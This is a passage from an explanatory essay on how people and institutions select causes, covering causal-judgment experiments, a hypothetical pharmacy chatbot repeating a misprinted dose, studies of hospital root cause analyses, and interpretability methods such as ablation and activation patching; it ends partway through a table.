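misprint: 1 − 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.999

copying: 1 − 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.109.

Another analyst compares many different models on a set of leaflets known to be faulty. Nine in ten of these leaflets have a misprinted dose (the rest have other faults), but only one model in ten copies figures unchecked. For the same wrong answer, the scores become

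misprint: 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19

copying: 1 − 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.99.

Both calculations involve the same customer, leaflet and chatbot answer, and neither analyst has made a mistake. The cause changes from the leaflet to the model only because the analysts used different reference classes.

This problem doesn't arise in the experiments because the experimenter supplies the reference class. Alex's dice have fixed odds, and the department has one policy on pens. In a real incident nobody supplies it, and an analyst may adopt the one that is familiar from their job. A pharmacy manager sees thousands of good leaflets and a single model, while a model tester sees dozens of models and keeps a folder of bad documents to try on them. I expect each would find the other's choice of cause slightly unreasonable.

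Changing the reference class can affect which cause people pick only up to a point. If the chatbot read the leaflet and never opened the old dose table, the leaflet was the source of the error, however common bad tables are. Woodward reports unpublished experiments with simulated collisions that support this. When one object reached the target first, as Suzy's rock did, people gave it the highest possible rating and the pre-empted object zero, whatever the base rates.

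The formula also gives a bad habit a lower score as the habit becomes more common. If misprints stay at one in a hundred while unchecked copying spreads from 10% of answers to 90%, wrong doses rise from 0.1% of answers to 0.9%, but copying's score falls from 0.901 to 0.109. People who follow the formula will therefore be less inclined to call copying the cause as it does more damage.

Prescriptive norms might correct for this, but only if someone has already made the rule. In the version of the pen story where professors always took pens, participants still named the professor as the cause, because the rule forbade professors from taking them. So if a regulator banned chatbots from repeating doses unchecked, people might name the copying as the cause even if every chatbot did it.

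### Where the formula goes wrong

One of the cases that Gerstenberg and Icard tested did not match the formula's prediction. In the version where E needed both balls to go through, the blockers stopped both, and E stayed where it was. Stopping either ball was enough to keep E from going through, so the non-event has a disjunctive structure, and the formula predicts that people will name the ball that usually gets stopped. They split evenly between the two balls, regardless of which one usually got stopped.

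This matters for AI failures because we can describe many of them as non-events. Suppose a right answer needs both an accurate leaflet and a model that reads it correctly, and one day the leaflet is wrong and the model misreads it. Either lapse was enough to prevent a right answer. An investigator who asks why the right answer didn't appear is in the position of the people watching the blocked balls, who had no preference. An investigator who asks why a wrong answer appeared may be closer to the login story, where people did have a preference.

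Games with more than two causes raise further problems. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) had people play ten rounds of a game with three urns, each holding 20 balls. One urn had 1 coloured ball, another had 10 and the third had 19. Players drew one ball from each urn and won if at least two were coloured. After their ten rounds, they watched somebody else win by drawing three coloured balls.

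No single draw was necessary, because the other two would have won the game anyway, so each draw's score is its probability times its sufficiency. If sufficiency is the probability of winning when that draw succeeds and the other two are left to chance, the scores are about 0.05, 0.48 and 0.50, from the emptiest urn to the fullest. Participants should therefore rate the draw from the fullest urn highest, just above the middle one. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the draws 5.52, 6.52 and 5.12 in the same order, so the draw from the fullest urn was rated lowest.

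Quillien and Lucas think people do something closer to computing a correlation. On their theory, people imagine alternatives that are likely but also close to what happened, and call C the cause if C and the outcome tend to occur together across those alternatives. In many imagined rounds, the fullest urn yields a coloured ball and the emptiest doesn't, so winning depends on the middle urn. To test whether the actual draws affect people's judgments, they ran the game again with a winner who drew a black ball from the fullest urn. This player needed coloured balls from both other urns, and participants rated the draw from the emptiest urn highest, at 7.65 against 6.36 for the middle one. Across the two games, the theory's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99, against 0.67 for the formula.

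Woodward thinks a simpler explanation will do, in which people find the most likely combination of draws that was enough to win and then pick the rarer draw in it. In the first game, the most likely winning pair is the draws from the middle and fullest urns. The draw from the middle urn is the rarer of the two, and participants picked it. But this rule adds a step to the formula, and the extra step gives the wrong answer in another of Quillien and Lucas's games.

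In that game the player needed an orange ball and a purple one to win. The orange urn had 95% coloured balls, one purple urn had 90% and the other had 5%. The player drew a coloured ball from all three. The most likely winning pair is orange plus purple from the 90% urn, and the purple ball is the less likely of the two, so by Woodward's recipe people should choose that purple draw. They rated the orange draw highest, at 7.44, against 6.17 for the 90% purple urn and 4.11 for the 5% one. The original formula gets this order right, with scores of about 0.91, 0.86 and 0.05, because the orange ball was the only one the player couldn't have won without. It also fitted the average ratings in this study better than Quillien and Lucas's own theory did, at 0.98 against 0.80.

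Another study used a kind of pinball machine. A flipper at the top sent the ball to one side, where a second flipper directed it into a winning bucket. The ball never went to the other side, but people gave the top flipper an average rating of 7.11 when the flipper there pointed away from its bucket and 4.95 when it pointed towards it. The pharmacy's unopened dose table could have the same effect. People would probably think the chatbot's use of the leaflet mattered a good deal if the table had the right dose, and less if the table had 50 mg, as the leaflet did.

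People's choices follow a pattern, but psychologists haven't settled on the rule behind it. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested a new model alongside the leading ones in a more realistic situation, where causes only made their effects probable and some causes were further back in the chain than others. The new model did as well as the leading ones, but all of them had shortcomings.

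### Choosing what to change

Suppose people do mostly name the rare factor when all the factors were needed, and the common factor when any one of them would have been enough. Whether they should depends on what they want the answer for.

One proposal is that people pick the cause that is the best point of intervention. A lit match will start a fire in a forest full of dry leaves, but more leaves won't. On this account, people name the match because it is the thing to act on next time, and they name the professor because enforcing the rule is the way to keep pens on the desk. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, by Henne, O'Neill and colleagues, provides some indirect support. In four experiments with videos, people also favoured norm-violating factors when they judged what would cause a future outcome, which is the kind of judgment needed to plan an intervention.

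But the forest example is about starting a fire, and an investigator wants to prevent one. When an outcome needs both factors, removing either one prevents it, so the investigator has no reason to prefer the rarer one. Defenders of the proposal reply that naming the rare factor helps people who want to produce the outcome and doesn't harm people who want to prevent it. That might explain how a general habit arose, but it doesn't help the pharmacy, which wants to prevent wrong doses.

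When either factor alone would have caused the failure, the proposal works much better for prevention. Suppose the chatbot consults both the leaflet and the old dose table and repeats an error from either. Leaflets are wrong for 1% of drugs and the table for 20%, and a customer asks about a drug for which both are wrong. About 20.8% of drugs get a wrong answer. Correcting every leaflet lowers this to 20%, while correcting the table lowers it to 1%. The formula gives the table a score of 0.2 and the leaflet 0.01, so the cause people would name, the table, is also the one to fix.

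The reasoning so far depends only on how common the factors are. Woodward objects that if we take "best intervention" literally, how hard a factor is to change should also matter, and rare factors, such as lightning, can be very hard to change. Misprints may be rare because the printer already employs three proofreaders. Hiring a fourth would then cost a lot and catch little, while getting the chatbot to check doses against a second source might take an afternoon. Woodward suggests testing whether difficulty affects which cause people select. The experiments on frequency and norms don't show that people in general name whatever they can fix, though investigators may well do so.

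### Guessing which cause was at work

Woodward credits another proposal to the psychologist Patricia Cheng, which is that people treat disjunctive stories like a medical diagnosis. If either of two diseases could produce a patient's symptoms and the doctor doesn't know which one the patient has, the sensible guess is the more common disease. The same reasoning would explain why people name the more common factor in disjunctive stories.

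Oddly, participants have nothing to guess, because the stories tell them that Suzy and Billy both logged in. They would have to be answering a question about cases where the facts are missing, and that answer doesn't help an investigator who has a complete log. If the pharmacy had lost its logs and knew only that the error came from the leaflet or the table, the table would be a good guess. Once the logs were found, how often tables are wrong in general would be irrelevant to what caused this error.

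Conjunctive structures need a less direct explanation. When a fire takes both a match and dry leaves, it makes no sense to ask which of them produced it. People might instead ask what would explain the absence of a fire. A missing match or a lack of dry leaves would each be enough, but missing matches are more common, so people would pick the match. This explanation gives the right result for the fire, but it wrongly predicts that, with the two blocked balls, people would name the one that usually gets stopped.

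### Causes that work in many circumstances

A cause is robustly sufficient if it would have led to the outcome across a wide range of circumstances. Woodward's example is malnutrition. It may not kill anyone by itself, but a malnourished person can die of any one of many infections. If the infection that killed the patient hadn't come along, another might have, but without the malnutrition the patient would have survived them all.

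The formula selects the infection, because any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition. Woodward expects doctors filling in a death certificate to do the same, while somebody in public health might well choose malnutrition. He knows of no experiments on cases like this, but thinks people should choose malnutrition, whatever they actually do, because strengthening the patient's immune system is a better plan than fending off infections one at a time.

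Unchecked copying looks a lot like malnutrition. Suppose the chatbot draws on 100 documents, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a wrong dose. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Correcting the leaflet that misled this customer fixes only one document, whereas a model that checked its figures would be protected against wrong doses in all of them, and in future documents too. Yet in the pharmacy's own reference class the misprint scores 0.999 and the copying 0.109, so an investigator who goes with the intuitive answer will correct the leaflet and leave the chatbot free to copy the next wrong dose.

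The argument depends partly on how it divides up the factors. It counts malnutrition as one factor but each infection as a separate one. If "some infection or other" were a single factor, removing it would save the patient just as surely. The same goes for "some misprint or other". That leaves the practical claim that one change to the model is easier than keeping every document free of errors, which is plausible for most pharmacies but would have to be checked.

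Naming a cause can also help the listener. *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024) asked people to work out the hidden rule that turned draws from several urns into an outcome. Those who also heard which draw someone had selected as the cause came significantly closer to the rule than those who saw only the draws and outcomes, or who got other information about which draws were relevant. If you know that people name the rare factor when every factor was needed, then hearing them name a rare factor is some evidence that every factor was needed.

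This presumably depends on speaker and listener having the same idea of what is rare. Someone who reads "the cause was unchecked copying" and assumes that most models copy unchecked might conclude that copying is enough to produce wrong doses, even from a correct leaflet. The analyst meant only that most of the models in the comparison didn't copy. Stating the comparison, for example "compared with other models reading the same faulty leaflets", would prevent the misunderstanding.

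## What happened when hospitals searched for root causes?

The pharmacy example is invented, but hospitals have spent about thirty years naming causes and choosing repairs after real harm to patients. Their record is discouraging, although researchers have mostly studied what hospitals decided to do, and much less often whether patients became safer.

### How a hospital carries out an RCA

Root cause analysis (RCA) began in engineering as a way to find hidden faults in production processes. Health services took it up in the 1990s, according to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, required them to conduct an RCA after a "sentinel event", an incident that causes death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*, a page on an American government website, dates this rule to 1997, while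 the Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Saves Lives Timeline* gives 1995.

RCA is a box of tools more than a single procedure, so hospitals do it differently. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) is an attempt by an American non-profit to set a standard. A review that follows it goes roughly like this:

1. Within 72 hours, one person scores the incident by how severe the harm was, or could have been, and how likely it is to happen again. A high score triggers a review.
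2. The hospital's leaders appoint four to six people. Nobody who took part in the incident can join, but the team interviews those who did and, where possible, the patient or family.
3. The team visits the scene, examines the equipment and draws a flow diagram of what happened. It compares this with what should have happened and asks why each departure occurred.
4. It writes down the contributing factors, with evidence for each one.
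5. It proposes actions. The chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each of them and gives a reason for any rejection.
6. A named person carries out each action, and somebody checks by a set date whether it worked.

In step 3, the team chooses what to compare the event with, and that choice tends to favour one kind of cause. The obvious standard for what should have happened is the hospital's written policy, so the team first finds the places where somebody didn't follow it. In the pen example, people named the professor as the cause for much the same reason.

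The foundation tries to counteract this by refusing to accept "human error" as a root cause. If a well-trained person with good intentions makes a mistake in their usual working environment, something about the system made the mistake easy, and the next person could make it too, even if the first is disciplined or retrained. A team that finds a nurse's mistake therefore has to ask what led to it.

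### The wrong lens, twice

Peerally and colleagues open their critique with a real case from a large hospital. An experienced eye surgeon led a routine cataract operation, and the patient received the wrong lens. The staff soon noticed, took the patient back to the operating room and safely redid the procedure. The RCA found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the room and an assistant had brought another, which was the wrong one. The investigators concluded that the incident happened because there was more than one lens in the room and the double-checking process had failed.

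The hospital then wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's individual responsibility for selecting the lens. It also set up a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the hospital put the wrong lens into another patient, and this time the surgeon had picked the lens.

Both of the causes that the investigators named pass the "but for" test, so they weren't wrong about the first operation. But none of the changes on that list keeps a second lens out of the room, and a poster about double checks doesn't ensure that anyone does one. The protocol guarded against an assistant's mistake by relying on the surgeon, and then a surgeon made the mistake. In effect, the hospital had asked why the assistant's lens went in rather than the surgeon's. If it had asked why an operation could go ahead with a wrong lens, whoever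 had chosen it, it might have looked for a safeguard that didn't depend on one person's attention. (That diagnosis is an inference from the case. Peerally and colleagues present it simply as a lesson the hospital didn't learn.)

"The problem with root cause analysis" lists eight problems with the method in hospitals. The first is its name, which encourages investigators to tell a simple story in which one thing led to another. Another is the quality of the investigations. Investigators have to piece events together from medical records, staff rotas and interviews with people who may not want to talk. Hospitals usually give this work to local staff, while other high-risk industries use expert accident investigators.

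Local staff also have to keep working with the people they investigate, which is one reason for what Peerally and colleagues call political hijack. A team may stop when it reaches a "cause of mutual convenience", one that leaves out whatever the organisation thinks it can't change. *A Job for Philosophers* would lead us to expect this circular reasoning, in which willingness to change something determines whether it counts as the cause.

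*Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) describes an extreme example. Near the end of a kidney transplant, the surgeon asked for 3,000 units of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, and the anaesthetist accidentally gave 30,000. The resulting bleeding ruined the new kidney, and the patient went back to dialysis. The surgeon, who was influential at the hospital, complained furiously about incompetence. The hospital's patient safety officer tried to investigate systemic causes, but everyone involved had already decided whose fault it was. The hospital dismissed the anaesthetist, the root cause analysis drew conclusions only about him, and nobody did anything to make another tenfold overdose less likely.

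The list also includes blame. Hospitals encourage staff to see RCA as blame-free, but disciplinary hearings and court cases continue, and the mismatch confuses and distresses people. Peerally and colleagues want to keep accountability, since some incidents do involve neglect, but with a clear division between the people who investigate to learn and the people who judge conduct.

The other four problems mostly concern what happens once the team has its causes:

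- Teams tend to settle for reminders and similar measures when the trouble lies in badly designed equipment. Estimates of how many recommended actions hospitals carry out range from 45% to 70%.
- The people who reported the incident, and those who could face the next one, often don't hear the findings.
- Each RCA covers one incident in one organisation. A hospital can therefore spend heavily on preventing a very rare event and neglect the conditions that allowed it.
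- So many people and companies contribute to an incident that none of them is responsible for fixing it. A hospital has no authority over the firms that supply its drugs and equipment, so its investigators may turn a supplier's problem into one for the hospital's own staff.

Peerally and colleagues compare an RCA that goes wrong in these ways to a tombstone, a memorial that mainly lets the hospital claim it did something.

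### Asking why five times

The "five whys", a popular technique from Toyota's production system, makes the simple story almost unavoidable. The team asks why the incident happened, then asks why about each answer until it has five, and treats the fifth answer as the root cause.

*The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) applies the method to a case where a patient received medication meant for somebody else. One team might find that nobody checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, because the ward's wristband printer was broken, because a label had jammed, because the printer was badly designed. Another team might skip the jam, ask why the hospital had bought an unreliable printer, and conclude that people don't regard "non-clinical" equipment as critical to safety. A third might start with two patients with similar names sharing a room, and trace that through a nursing shortage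 and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of "just get the job done".

All three chains are correct, but each makes someone different responsible for the repair: the printer's manufacturer in the first, the purchasing department in the second, and whoever shapes the culture on the wards in the third. The technique gives a team no reason to prefer one chain over another.

Card compares these chains with a full diagram of the incident, which has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. The five whys would target one of these factors, or perhaps two, which is under 3% of the total. That percentage is weak evidence against the method, because dividing the factors more finely would lower it, and many of them may not be worth acting on. The disagreement between the three chains is a stronger objection.

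Card also rejects the assumption that the most distant cause is the best one to fix. If a hospital could install one perfect safeguard anywhere in the diagram, it should choose a point close to the patient, such as making it impossible to give a drug without checking the wristband. Why wristbands go missing would then no longer matter for preventing this kind of error. Distant causes can still be good targets. Changing a culture of getting the job done would probably prevent many other kinds of incident too, though it is much harder than buying a bar-code reader.

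Teachers of the five whys like to tell a story about the Washington Monument, which was supposedly crumbling under harsh cleaning chemicals. The cleaners were removing pigeon droppings, the pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders came for the midges, and the midges came because the monument was the first to light up at dusk. The solution was to turn the lights on an hour later. Card reports that the monument was the Lincoln Memorial, that water did the damage and that pigeons had nothing to do with it. The midges were real, and delaying the lights reduced their numbers by about 85%. But tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back on. The analysis identified a cause that somebody could change but did not account for the purpose of the lights.

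### Weak and strong repairs

Researchers can seldom tell from a report whether the investigators found the right causes, so they have mostly graded the repairs. The usual scale is the action hierarchy, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in 2001 from a ranking that other industries had long used to protect workers. It ranks an action mainly by how little it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. These examples come from the National Patient Safety Foundation's guidance:

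| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubes that physically can't connect to the wrong device; the same model of medication pump throughout the hospital; removing unnecessary steps |
| Intermediate | Checklists; computer alerts about drug interactions; extra staff at busy times |
| Weaker | Double checks; warning labels; new policies; training |

By this standard, the lens hospital's protocol, training and poster were all weaker actions, and only the better documentation might have counted as intermediate. The National Patient Safety Foundation accepts that weaker actions are often necessary, but doubts that they are enough on their own. It asks for at least one intermediate or stronger action from every review.

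In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018) graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses (RCAs) of sentinel events in the Australian state of Victoria between 2010 and 2015. They rated only 8% of the recommendations as strong, the top category, and 72% of the RCAs contained no strong recommendation.

The results from Hong Kong were worse. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined 214 reports that the city's 43 public hospitals and institutes produced over two years. Of the 760 recommendations in those reports, 2% were strong and 82% were weak. Training and education accounted for 61%.

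Kwok and colleagues also sorted the 504 root causes in these reports. They classed 49% as system faults, 46% as staff behaviour and 4% as patient factors. They counted system faults somewhat generously, including 87 causes concerning education and training. Without those, the system share falls to 32%.

The most common root cause, at 30%, was that staff had violated a policy or guideline. In safety research, a violation is a deliberate departure from the rules, but many of these reports recorded only that somebody had forgotten a step or hadn't been aware of the situation. The usual remedy was to discuss the incident at a meeting or re-educate the person. In one case, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The report didn't explain what was unclear, but recommended describing the incident at a training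 forum and a nurses' meeting.

*Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 11 such studies from six countries or territories. Of the 4,579 recommendations in those studies, 3,262 could be placed on the hierarchy, and 6.8% of those 3,262 were strong. Another 14% of the full 4,579 were too vague to classify. The Victoria and Hong Kong studies are among the 11 and together supplied about two-fifths of the recommendations, so the review doesn't independently confirm their figures.

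In the most recent large study, *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues examined 300 investigations of the most serious incidents, 100 from each of three Australian states, covering 2022 and 2023. They made 1,314 classifications of 1,006 recommendations, because a recommendation could fall under more than one grade.

| Study | What the researchers graded | Weak | Medium | Strong |
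|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 1,137 recommendations | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 760 recommendations | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| Lea and colleagues | 3,262 recommendations | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 1,314 classifications | 43% | 51% | 6% |

The column for strong actions is fairly consistent. The split between weak and medium actions is less reliable because it depends on fine distinctions. Writing a new policy counts as weak, for example, but in these studies revising an old one counts as medium. Such revisions made up well over a third of the medium classifications in the 2025 study, so the improvement over the Hong Kong results may partly reflect a preference for editing policies over running training sessions.

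Bowditch and colleagues also classified the contributing factors. Of their 1,458 classifications, 47% concerned people, 19% the organisation and 2% factors outside it. The 47% includes the patient's own condition and communication within teams, so it isn't the share that blamed somebody. Only 17% of all classifications concerned individual staff, for instance their decisions. Still, 32 of the 300 investigations listed only factors about people.

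The average investigation identified about three contributing factors, and 23% identified none. Human factors experts, who study how people interact with equipment and working conditions, often find 15 or 16 when they investigate aviation incidents. It is strange to investigate a death or serious injury and record no contributing factors, though a longer list isn't automatically better, since anyone can add causes to it.

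Only 39% of these investigations used root cause analysis (RCA), so the results don't reflect that method alone. Nearly all the investigators said they had taken a systems approach, which looks at how people, equipment and organisations interact instead of looking for the person who made the mistake.

### England drops the method

In March 2020, England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a replacement for the rules under which its organisations had carried out RCAs. The old rules required a further investigation of every serious incident. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* still requires one for some deaths, but otherwise gives organisations more freedom to investigate where they expect to learn something. They can choose not to investigate an incident if they already understand its causes and are working to address them.

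The framework promotes various systems-based methods and rejects those that assume "simplistic, linear identification of a single cause". Part of the pressure for this came from mental health care. Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues (2025), in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, reviewed the literature on investigating suicides and found that the main criticism of RCA was that it oversimplified causation. A suicide may result from many things interacting over a long time, mostly where clinicians can't see them, and one study in the review concluded that investigators rarely find a root cause.

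NHS England also separates learning from blame. Its framework excludes any attempt to apportion blame, determine culpability or preventability, or identify the cause of death. Coroners, the police, employers and professional regulators must deal with those questions entirely separately.

This applies the distinction between causal relevance and blame to an institution, and it should make staff more willing to talk. But judgments about duty may still enter the investigation. If people pick out Jack's failure to water the plant because he had promised to do it, investigators will probably also rely on ideas about who was supposed to do what when choosing which factors to mention. Excluding preventability is also puzzling, because a factor is causally relevant only if changing it could have made a difference. Presumably NHS England wants to stop investigators from concluding that a particular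 death was avoidable, which is the finding a lawyer would look for.

Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared root cause analysis (RCA) reports with systems-based reports from one mental health organisation. They used all seven systems-based reports from a year under the new framework and seven randomly selected from the 28 RCA reports of an earlier year. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions from a tool for reviewing investigations. The systems-based reports averaged 1.73 and the RCA reports 1.09. The score for how well investigators had involved the people affected by the incident rose most, from 0.86 to the maximum of 2.

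Reports score better on one of the eight questions if they avoid counterfactual reasoning. Taken literally, this criterion would rule out any claim of causal relevance. It is probably meant to discourage remarks that all would have been well if the nurse had followed the policy, which are seldom helpful even though they are usually true.

The systems-based reports were better than the RCA reports, but they didn't offer a better mix of solutions. Challinor and colleagues classified the solutions using a simplified hierarchy whose lowest tier is administrative controls, such as training and policy updates. Administrative controls made up 89% of the solutions in the systems-based reports and 82% in the RCA reports.

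With only seven reports of each kind, all from one organisation, the gap could easily be chance. The systems-based reports were all about homicides and non-accidental deaths, while the RCA reports also covered a medication error and a case of physical decline, which may call for different repairs. The systems-based reports also contained many more solutions, about 19 each compared with 8, so they had more non-administrative ones in total, 15 compared with 10. The quality scores are biased towards the systems-based reports, because the scoring tool was designed for that kind of investigation and includes credit for using that approach. The study therefore doesn't establish which approach leads to stronger repairs, but it doesn't support the hope that a new method would be enough.

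### Is the method at fault?

Defenders of RCA reply that hospitals do it badly. The National Patient Safety Foundation blames disappointing results partly on the lack of any standard for what an RCA in health care involves. It accepts the critics' objection to the name and also objects that the name mentions only analysis, when the purpose is to act. The foundation thought the term was too well established to drop, so it added "and Action", which is where the 2 in RCA2 comes from. It considers an RCA a waste of time unless someone carries out the actions and measures their effect.

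*Trolling the RCA* (2017), a newsletter from the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions, answers the critics more bluntly: "The problem is doing it right and what you do with it." On the lens case, it usefully points out that wrong-lens operations had been happening one at a time in many hospitals. More than twenty years earlier, such operations had prompted its writers to develop one of the first protocols for a surgical timeout, a pause in which the team confirms what it is about to do. On this view, investigators had learned the lesson long ago, but hospitals had failed to share it.

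Some evidence supports the defenders of RCAs. PSNet cites a 2013 study in which Veterans Affairs facilities that performed fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of adverse events than those that performed more. This is only a correlation, and a well-run hospital may both investigate more and harm fewer patients. Staff who take part in incident reviews also think well of them. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 99 people, mostly Australian health service staff, about reviews of all kinds. Of these, 95% agreed that reviews are valuable for improving safety. Reviews are meant to prevent incidents from happening again, but only 68% agreed that they help do this.

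The defence is hard to refute, because its supporters can always blame an unsuccessful RCA on poor execution. A hospital choosing a method needs to know how well it works when the hospital's own staff use it. If RCA works only with expert investigators, plenty of time and managers who will pay for the repairs, most hospitals can't expect much from it.

But the defenders may be right that changing the method won't help much. The English organisation changed its method and still produced mostly administrative repairs. The people Bierbaum and colleagues interviewed described a "learned powerlessness". They expected nobody to accept a recommendation to change the wider system, so they wrote weaker ones that cost less. A better diagram of causes or a better name doesn't solve that problem. Independent investigators might solve it, if they had no reason to spare the organisation.

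### What the studies didn't measure

Almost all of this evidence concerns the strength of actions, which is only a proxy for what they achieve. Lea and colleagues found minimal evidence for using hierarchies that rank actions by strength in health care, and Peerally and Dixon-Woods write that nobody has properly evaluated them in that setting. A tube that can't fit the wrong socket plausibly works better than a reminder. But if the ranking is wrong for some kinds of hospital work, a low share of strong actions is weaker evidence about RCA than it seems. Strong actions can also backfire. For example, a hospital that removes a dangerous drug from a ward may later find that some patients there needed it.

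Whether the same harm happens again is the obvious thing to measure, but none of the 11 studies in Lea and colleagues' review reported it comprehensively. In one study, local managers judged that 84% of 277 actions had made things better or much better and that none had made them worse, though managers may not be impartial about their own hospital's work. Another study covered 302 RCAs over eight years at a single medical centre and found that similar events kept recurring. We can't tell from this whether the RCAs had any effect, because we don't know how often the events would have happened without them.

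Some arithmetic shows how little a single repeat reveals. Suppose a hospital performs 2,500 cataract operations a year and the wrong lens goes in once in every 5,000 (these numbers are invented). It should expect half an incident a year. If incidents are independent and the expected number is λ, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λ),

which is about 39% when λ is 0.5. If the new protocol halves the risk, λ is 0.25 and the chance is about 22%. A repeat within the year is therefore only 1.8 times as likely if the protocol did nothing as it is if the protocol cut the risk in half. The second wrong lens shows that the hospital hadn't eliminated the problem, but it is weak evidence that the changes were useless.

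Counting incidents across many hospitals would help, but staff report only a minority of them. A hospital that persuades its staff to report more could appear to be getting more dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

These studies are about hospitals, so applying them to AI requires inference. The most important difference is that a developer can rerun a model on the same question before and after a repair and count the failures, while nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient with one thing changed. A developer who has those counts doesn't need a hierarchy of actions to guess whether the repair had any effect. AI developers therefore have much less excuse than hospitals for lacking outcome data.

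Reruns have limits, though. The developer has to keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and the documents it retrieved, just as a hospital should set aside the equipment involved in an incident. The wrong-lens case also shows why a repair shouldn't be tested only on the failure that prompted it. A chatbot that now gets this drug right may still copy a misprint about another one, so the tests need to include other drugs and other kinds of error. Reruns also test only the software, so they can't show whether a customer would have noticed a warning, or what a manager would have done if the developer had described the risk more clearly.

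The ranking of repairs may need to change as well. Training is a weak action in a hospital partly because staff leave or forget what they learned, and because retraining one nurse doesn't affect the others. Retraining a model changes every copy that uses the new weights, and the change lasts as long as those weights are in use. Retraining could still fail in some situations or create new errors, but a developer can test for both. An instruction in the system prompt to check every dose is like a new hospital policy, since it works only if the model follows it. A filter in ordinary software that blocks any dose missing from a verified table is closer to the tube that fits only one socket. The filter is probably the strongest of these repairs, but the developer can measure whether it is.

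The findings about investigators should carry over with little change, because they depend on organisations, not on whether the case involves a patient or a program. Three teams could still each ask "why" five times and end, respectively, at the printing works, the developer's reward scheme and the pharmacy's staffing budget. Each company would still find it easiest to blame a cause that it could fix cheaply or that was somebody else's responsibility. Engineers can fear for their jobs as much as anaesthetists do. And a pharmacy that rents its chatbot has no more power over the model's training than a hospital has over a printer's design, so it will probably add a line asking customers to confirm every dose with a pharmacist, which counts as a warning label on the hospitals' scale.

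## What do interpretability tools measure when they locate a cause?

AI developers have another advantage over hospitals. They can stop a model partway through an answer, change one of the values inside it and let it finish. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, do this routinely, and they often conclude that one part of a network caused the network's behavior. Their methods are versions of the "but for" test, so the results depend on which value the researcher substitutes.

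Language models are transformers, networks whose layers each contain two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for instance from the "50 mg" in the leaflet to the position where the model is about to write a dose. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position. Both add their outputs to a running total that later layers read. At the end, the network assigns every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability.

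Researchers often measure an effect by the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. If the logit of "50" is 3 higher than the logit of "5", the model is e³, or about 20, times as likely to write "50" as "5".

### Removing a component

Ablation means disabling a component to see whether a behaviour disappears. A researcher runs the prompt normally, runs it again while overwriting the component's output with an uninformative value, and compares the difference between the logits for "50" and "5" in the two runs. If the lead of "50" over "5" falls from 3 to −1, the component was necessary for the error, because without it the model favours "5".

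Researchers test whether a component causes a model's answer by altering the component's output and checking whether the answer changes, but they alter it in different ways. Some overwrite the output with zeros and others add random noise, and *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reports no consensus on the best practice. Another option is to substitute the component's average output over many prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. Zeros can also create internal states unlike any that arise in normal use, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying the models that score answers during training. If the answer then changes, the strange state may be responsible, rather than the loss of the component's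 contribution.

Ablating a component also removes all of its functions at once. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations represent that the sentence is in English, that it is a factual statement about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these could stop the model from answering "Rome".

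### Copying a value from another run

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a component's value with the one it had on a different prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the usual procedure with three runs. The researcher first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which gives "Paris", and saves the activations. The second run uses "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce "Paris" in this context. The researcher then repeats the third run for other layers and positions.

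The other prompt determines what patching can find. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model stores the language. Patching misses components that do the same thing on both prompts, no matter how much the answer depends on them. Hesslow made the same point about conditions that two cases share.

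For the pharmacy's chatbot, a natural pair is a failing run, in which the leaflet says 50 mg, and a good run with the corrected leaflet. We can then patch in two directions. Copying a component's good value into the failing run tests whether its actual value was necessary for the error. Copying the failing value into the good run tests whether it is sufficient for the error. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, and they call the run that shows the behaviour of interest the "clean" one. (For someone investigating an error, confusingly, the clean run is the one that went wrong.)

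The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose two attention heads each carry the figure from the leaflet to the answer, and we patch one of them.

| | Good value into the failing run | Failing value into the good run |
|---|---|---|
| The error needs both heads | The error disappears | No error appears |
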